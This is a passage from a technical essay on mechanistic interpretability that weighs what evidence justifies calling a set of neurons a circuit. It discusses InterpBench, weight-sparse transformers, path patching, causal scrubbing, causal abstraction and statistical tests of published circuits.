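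Compiled weights also differ from those that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to narrow this gap with 86 small transformers trained to contain specified circuits, most of them taken from Tracr programs. During training, the experimenters swap activations between inputs and reward the model when its output changes as the specified circuit's would. An earlier version of this method failed to produce the intended circuits. The benchmark uses a stricter version that also penalises the model when components outside the circuit affect its output.

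The experimenters then tested search methods against these known circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one by one by patching, was substantially better at finding the true circuit than Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn what to keep. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from attribution patching with integrated gradients. That second result is encouraging for the faster gradient-based rankings, but ACDC works with units as coarse as whole attention heads, so the comparison is weak evidence about lists of individual neurons.

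*InterpBench* describes its models as realistic for their size, but they are very small and each implements only one algorithm. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, so its circuits overlap. The researchers therefore see the benchmark as a minimum standard that a method must meet before it can be trusted on larger models. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing about how a method will perform on those models.

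### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model on ordinary data but keep its connections sparse enough to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries, or channels, of the residual stream.

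The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Their pruning method gives every node an on/off switch. A node can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average activation over the training data. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

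In one task, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, including two neurons in the first MLP block. These neurons write to two channels of the stream. One channel is positive after either kind of opening quote, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first channel to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote.

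This is much closer to a circuit in the strict sense than a list of two neurons with high recovery, because the result includes the connections and a person can follow the signal from the opening quote to the answer. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar training loss. Imposing sparsity *during* training seems to matter, since *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from vision transformers after training made their circuits larger on average. Circuit size also depended heavily on the search. Quadrupling its penalty for size shrank the unpruned model's circuits from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%.

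Gao and colleagues also gave their search considerable freedom. They retuned its settings for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time, and rescaled the pruned model's final logits. Their learned switches produced much smaller circuits than an attribution ranking did. However, the approach resembles Subnetwork Probing, which did relatively badly on *InterpBench*, so a smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate.

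Besides measuring the pruning score, they ablated only the circuit. This severely damaged the model's performance, so the selected nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. They also tested predictions about the unpruned model on another task, in which it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. The circuit they found averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should add to it. Both changes caused errors in the unpruned model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

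The circuit predicted mistakes that the search had not used, which is stronger evidence than another high score on the original prompts. The bracket explanation is still incomplete, because it leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels.

Gao and colleagues also tried activation patching in early experiments. It gave good scores more easily than mean ablation, but the circuits were less complete. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the model that copies the name forward. Mean ablation replaces activations with their averages over the training data, which removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

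They acknowledge that the circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a strict resampling test. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other input should not hurt performance. This test was much harder to pass than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should hurt performance far more often than they help.

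### A replication that questions the circuits

In February 2026, another researcher published a replication that challenges this argument. Its models were trained on simple stories instead of Python code, and its tasks were choosing a pronoun or a punctuation mark. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. The advantage was weaker for punctuation, where only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. The researcher then tested in several ways whether the circuits matched what the original models did.

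One test used an arbitrary rule: the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The original model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but if pruning can produce a circuit for an arbitrary rule, it may be creating a mechanism instead of finding one in the original model.

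The researcher also compared components before and after pruning. In the original model, one attention head looked mainly at the person's name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every word because pruning had removed all the nodes that control attention. The head still worked because the remaining nodes carried a signal only at names. Other nodes changed roles. One responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

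Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the full model. In "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", referring to Rita. The pruning prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by a shortcut, choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of the researcher's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

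Normalisation partly explains how such small circuits succeed. Suppose the nodes that favour the right word add 10 to a residual stream of length 100. If pruning keeps only 1 of that 10 but also shrinks the stream to length 10, the signal is still a tenth of the stream. Normalisation then scales the stream back up, so the output layer receives the same signal from far fewer nodes. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its values in the original model, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scaling improved generalisation in one model but made it worse in a smaller one.

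These results challenge the claim that unusual activations rarely help. A search can look for the rare combinations that do help, even though the claim may be true of an arbitrary ablation. A researcher working on a related method suggested in the public discussion that a search can select ablations whose side effects cancel in the way the task requires. The proposed remedy was to ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded nodes, instead of always ablating all of them.

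The replication mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. Its author later suggested that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for the simple pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. The author presents the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against training models with sparse weights.

The replication didn't test the quote circuit, and some of the evidence for that circuit doesn't come from pruning. For example, the circuit's attention head appears to send the same query from every token. When Gao and colleagues checked this in the full model, fixing the query at a constant value increased the loss on the training data by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did. This is good evidence for one part of the mechanism. To rule out the kind of change found in the replication, researchers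 would also need to show that the two neurons and the attention pattern play the same roles before and after pruning.

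## What must be shown before a set of neurons is called a circuit

Premise 6 is that the neurons are connected in a computation that explains the output. Neither a high recovery score nor a successful ablation is evidence for this, because both measure the neurons' combined effect.

### Loose and strict definitions

Makou and colleagues use "circuit" in the loose sense, while Wang and colleagues use it in a way that is closer to the strict sense. Both describe a circuit as a set of nodes (such as neurons or attention heads) and edges (the interactions between them).

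A list of neurons alone therefore doesn't quite meet either definition. Researchers often include every link between the listed neurons by default. When they test the list by ablating everything else, those links stay intact, whether or not the model uses them for the task. The strict definition requires evidence about which links matter and what each neuron contributes.

### Testing a connection

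Every neuron in a transformer adds to the residual stream, and every neuron in a later layer reads from it. Six neurons in one layer and six in a later layer have 36 possible direct links at a single token position, and recovery scores may not be enough to tell which ones the model uses.

Two invented networks each have neurons a and b, which are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first network, b copies a, and the score is a + b. In the second, a and b read the input separately, and the score is min(2, 2a + b).

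| What the experimenter restores | Recovery when b copies a | Recovery when a and b are separate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only what b receives from a | 0.5 | 0 |

Denoising gives the same results for every set of neurons, although the networks are wired differently. Noising gives different results here, since removing a eliminates the first network's whole score and only half of the second's. But a researcher couldn't infer from that difference that b reads from a. The last row tests the connection itself.

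That test is path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced to measure how one component affects another along chosen routes. The experimenter changes the sender's activation only in the chosen receiver's input, and every other component still receives the original.

Suppose neuron a has an activation of 1.7 on "The parents" and 0.2 on "The parent", and each unit of a adds 0.8 to the input of a later neuron b. The experimenter runs the model on "The parents", calculates what b would be if a's activation were 0.2, and writes that value into b. Leaving out normalisation, b's input falls by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. If b uses a ReLU, which turns negative inputs into 0, an input of 2 falls to 0.8, and so b's activation also falls from 2 to 0.8. But an input of −3 falls to −4.2, and b stays at 0. The connection affects b only in the first case, even though the weights are the same in both, so reading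 the weights isn't enough to show that a connection matters on a given input.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. When they patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the repeated name. They also tested what the name movers do after attending to a name. Using the weights, they simulated a head attending perfectly to one name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. This was true in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

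Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Each block in a transformer can process a signal or let it pass by in the residual stream, so two blocks give four paths, and every further block doubles the number. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks and therefore about 16.8 million paths, even before anyone counts heads, neurons or token positions separately. Nobody can test them one by one. Instead, a researcher names the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds the original input to those and a different input to the rest, and measures how much the output changes:

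proportion explained = 1 − (change when only the named paths keep the original input) / (change when none of the paths under study does)

They applied this to induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" predicts "athan" after a later "N". In the standard explanation, one attention head marks "athan" as the token that followed "N", and a second, called an induction head, attends to the marked token and copies it. The model had two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks.

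An explanation of induction heads that many researchers regarded as well understood makes three claims about where the heads get their information. These claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the heads' effect on the loss when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%. The measure was strict because it counted every change in loss on every token, in either direction, but the explanation still left out most of what the heads did.

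Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a method of localisation, which doesn't show what the parts compute. A graph can therefore have connections and still explain very little. David, an interpretability researcher, reported such a case in GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoder features and gradients that estimated the connections between them. On five prompts, the feature with the largest final effect matched the model's top prediction only twice. For those two prompts, "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the", David looked at the three features that most strongly affected the final one. For each prompt, two had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. David tested only five prompts with one search method, and judging what a feature means is subjective. But David's criterion that each node and each edge should add something to the explanation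 is useful for premise 6.

### Testing what the parts represent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test an explanation of how a model computes something, as well as where the computation happens. The researcher writes the explanation as a small graph and states which part of the model corresponds to each step. The test then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

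In one example, a model takes three numbers and checks whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Under the proposed explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the answers, and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the experimenter can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works back from the output, making both kinds of replacement at every step. If the model still performs as well as before, the explanation passes the test.

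A test that also changes activations inside the circuit is harder to pass than an ordinary faithfulness test, which changes only those outside it. For a list of "plural neurons", an experimenter would also replace the listed neurons' activations on "The parents" with their activations on another plural subject, such as "The dogs". If the neurons represent only whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should still produce "are".

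Redwood Research prefers resampled activations to zeros or means because calling a component irrelevant usually means it carries no useful information about the particular input. Substituting an activation from another input removes that information but keeps the component's value in its normal range. According to Li and Janson, though, some of the damage from resampling comes from misleading information in the new value, so a failed test doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong.

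Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. The score depends only on which inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. Labelling a neuron "plural" or "singular" divides the sentences into the same two groups, so both labels would get the same score. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect explanation.

### Causal abstraction and its limits

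Causal abstraction is a more general theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network, changes both in the same way, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

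For agreement, the algorithm might have one variable, the number of the subject. Changing it from singular to plural changes the algorithm's answer from "is" to "are". To make the same change in the network, the experimenter runs it on "The parent" and patches in the matched activations from "The parents". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

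Whether a set of neurons counts as a circuit depends heavily on how the researcher may match variables to activations. The strictest option assigns each variable its own group of whole neurons. A linear map can match a variable to a combination of neurons, as in the learned directions that Makelov and colleagues studied. A nonlinear map can recode the whole layer before the researcher chooses what to patch.

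Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that essentially any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it if there is no limit on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's steps. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for any output, each layer has some activations that produce it. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and a network large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set activations that make the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

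The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used an algorithm for the indirect-object task with one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a powerful nonlinear map, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly on held-out prompts, although they couldn't do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task at around step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training. A linear map approached that accuracy only in the fully trained model.

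Patching whole neurons gives the researcher far less freedom, so this result doesn't directly count against it. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on a small network without attention, whole-neuron matching usually had the lowest accuracy of the three. But a map restricted this way can miss information, because a network may use information that isn't stored in separate neurons. They see no principled way to choose between a simple map that misses such information and a complex one that can match anything. Running the same procedure on an untrained model at least shows how much of the score comes from the map.

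### The indirect-object circuit under its own criteria

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for their circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit met the first, faithfulness, fairly well. To test the second, completeness, they removed the same subset of heads, K, from the circuit and the full model, then compared the two. They couldn't test every subset, so they chose K in three ways.

When they chose heads at random or removed a whole class of heads, the gap between circuit and model was small. When they built K one head at a time to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore failed the hardest test, and the subsets that produced the large gaps mixed heads from different classes and had no obvious interpretation.

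The third criterion, minimality, requires that for each head v there is a subset K of the other heads such that removing v after K has been removed noticeably changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, but some changed the score by only about 1% of the full model's logit difference. The requirement is lenient because the researchers could search for a favourable K.

They also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or negative name movers. It was about as faithful as the full one, but removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would not have distinguished the two because the heads are redundant. Removing all three name movers reduced the circuit's logit difference by only 5%.

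The full circuit did lead to a successful prediction. The model seems to detect which name appears twice, so repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence that did this made GPT-2 small rate the wrong name as more likely on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated the original name had no such effect, so the extra length wasn't responsible. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

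Their account also covers only attention heads, and they left every MLP neuron running. Removing all the MLP blocks after the first made the model unable to do the task, so even this well-known circuit leaves out neurons that the task needs.

### Six circuits and five hypothesis tests

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) addressed this with statistical tests on six published circuits. Two came from models compiled with Tracr, so their mechanisms were known. The other four were the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, and a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer model. All six consist of connections between attention heads and, where the model has them, MLP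 blocks.

Each test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researchers keep unless the data give good reason to reject it.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit beats the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Not rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Not rejected |
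| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one does, over 90% of the time | Not rejected for any connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

To test minimality, they needed examples of irrelevant connections, which they made by adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new connections. They assumed that the added path did nothing useful.

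The first three tests are the strict ones:

| Circuit | Equivalence (inputs on which the circuit beat the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Holds by construction | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Holds by construction | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
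| Python documentation | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the paper's main text counts the documentation circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections had a significantly larger effect than the irrelevant ones.

None of the four circuits found in trained models passed all three tests. But the equivalence test is questionable, because it counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each input. A circuit that always did trivially worse than the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. The other two failures are more informative, because about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's could be removed without changing faithfulness much.

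A poor circuit could also pass a strict test if there are too few prompts, because a circuit passes when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this would happen. Makou and colleagues did check their transfer test's sensitivity in their study of copying, and estimated that it had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

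The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and documentation circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. Even a large random circuit can perform badly if it omits something essential, so these results are good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary.

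To test partial necessity, Shi and colleagues compared the damage from removing each of four circuits with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The documentation circuit no longer passed when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

This test is hard to trust by itself. When the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A plausible reason is that replacing everything reproduces the model's run on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two prompts and can push the score further in the wrong direction.

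### Comparing methods and keeping only the chosen connections

*MIB* evaluates the methods that find circuits instead of individual circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion k, the two main scores are

CPR = the area under f(k)

CMD = the area between f(k) and 1

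CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD (circuit-model distance) is best at 0 and penalises any difference from the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.4 improves CPR but worsens CMD. The benchmark paper argues that researchers have used "faithfulness" for both aims. CMD is closer to the strict sense of a circuit, because an explanation of a model should include the components that work against the right answer.

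In the benchmark's comparisons, methods based on attribution or on learned on/off switches found the best circuits. In separate tests of locating a specific variable in a layer's activations, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the activations' ordinary dimensions. This is some support for working with a model's own units, but those dimensions are not always MLP neurons. The benchmark also specifies the corrupted input for every prompt, because changing that input changes the task.

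Makou and colleagues (2026) add two requirements that apply directly to lists of neurons. An experimenter should keep only the selected connections, not every connection that leaves a selected component, and should test each circuit on inputs from other conditions. They also suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, to make the result more stable. Most neuron studies cannot yet meet the first requirement because they select neurons but not connections.

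### A scale of claims

These standards are easier to apply as a scale than as a single test. Each step below supports a stronger claim than the one before it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. The neurons affect the output | Changing their activations has a larger effect than the same change in many matched random sets |
| 2. They carry information specific to the input | Giving them activations from another input of the same kind moves the answer towards that input's answer |
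| 3. They suffice under this contrast | Denoising restores most of the gap on new pairs of inputs, and both logits move as expected |
| 4. The behaviour is localised in them | It survives when everything else under study is ablated and fails when they are, under several corruptions and replacement values, and the same search in a suitable null model does clearly worse |
| 5. They form a circuit | Path patching confirms the connections, tests such as causal scrubbing support the role of each part, and the explanation predicts new behaviour in the unmodified model |

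The twelve nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B pass the first step but fail the second, because replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. Without the second step, a researcher might have called them a circuit for capitals.

Reaching the third step doesn't show whether the model needs the neurons. If either of two neurons is sufficient, each can reach this step alone, but only the pair can reach the fourth.

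Some results in small models come close to the highest step. The agreement circuit in the billion-parameter Pythia model meets much of the fourth step, and its attention head connects its two groups of neurons. The circuit for closing quotation marks in the weight-sparse model goes further because each part has a stated role that a person can follow, but neither circuit is a complete explanation yet.

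### The "an" neuron on this scale

Neuron 892 in GPT-2 Large clearly reaches the first step, since patching it alone recovered half of the logit difference between "an" and "a".

It also reaches the second step, at least for the "apple" and "lemon" prompts that Miller and Neo tested. Its activation is correlated with "an" in ordinary text, which makes it less likely that the result was specific to that pair, but this is only a correlation. A stronger test would patch the neuron on many pairs of nouns.

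For the third step, 50% recovery from one neuron is impressive, but it is only half of the effect on one pair, so the neuron could fairly be called "partly sufficient for choosing 'an' over 'a'". The fourth step needs evidence that the behaviour depends on the neuron in ordinary runs and continues without the other neurons. The activation data are evidence against this, because they suggest that other parts of the model can also produce "an".

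The fifth step is the furthest from complete. Researchers have good evidence for the connection from neuron 892 to the prediction, but they haven't found the connections into the neuron. Path patching from earlier heads and neurons into neuron 892 would be the natural next experiment. Until those connections are found, "an output neuron for 'an'" is a more precise description than "the 'an' circuit".

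### Whether the strict standard is too demanding

Few published circuits would reach the fifth step. The indirect-object circuit failed the hardest completeness test in the paper that introduced it, and all three of the strict tests that Shi and colleagues applied. Of the circuits they tested in trained models, one in a two-layer model came closest to passing. If only perfect explanations count as circuits, the term may apply to almost nothing outside compiled models.

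Results that fall short of a complete mechanism are still worth keeping, because many purposes don't need a full explanation. An engineer who wants to change a model's answer needs neurons that change it reliably, and the "say a capital" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B did this for most of the questions that Arora and colleagues tried. A partial circuit can also suggest useful experiments, such as the test in which repeated names confused GPT-2 small.

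The objection is a good reason to value the lower steps, but not to call them by the highest step's name. An engineer who changes an answer by intervening on a few neurons has shown that those neurons reliably control the answer on the inputs tested. Calling them a circuit invites readers to expect more, for example that switching the neurons off will remove the behaviour, or that monitoring them will detect every instance of it. Backup components can make both expectations wrong.

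Researchers lose little by using a weaker name, such as "neurons that restore the plural verb on these pairs" or "a set that preserves the behaviour under mean ablation". Those who prefer the loose sense of "circuit" can keep it, as Makou and colleagues do, if they also state their definition and procedure. The strict sense requires some tested account, even if imperfect, of how the parts work together.
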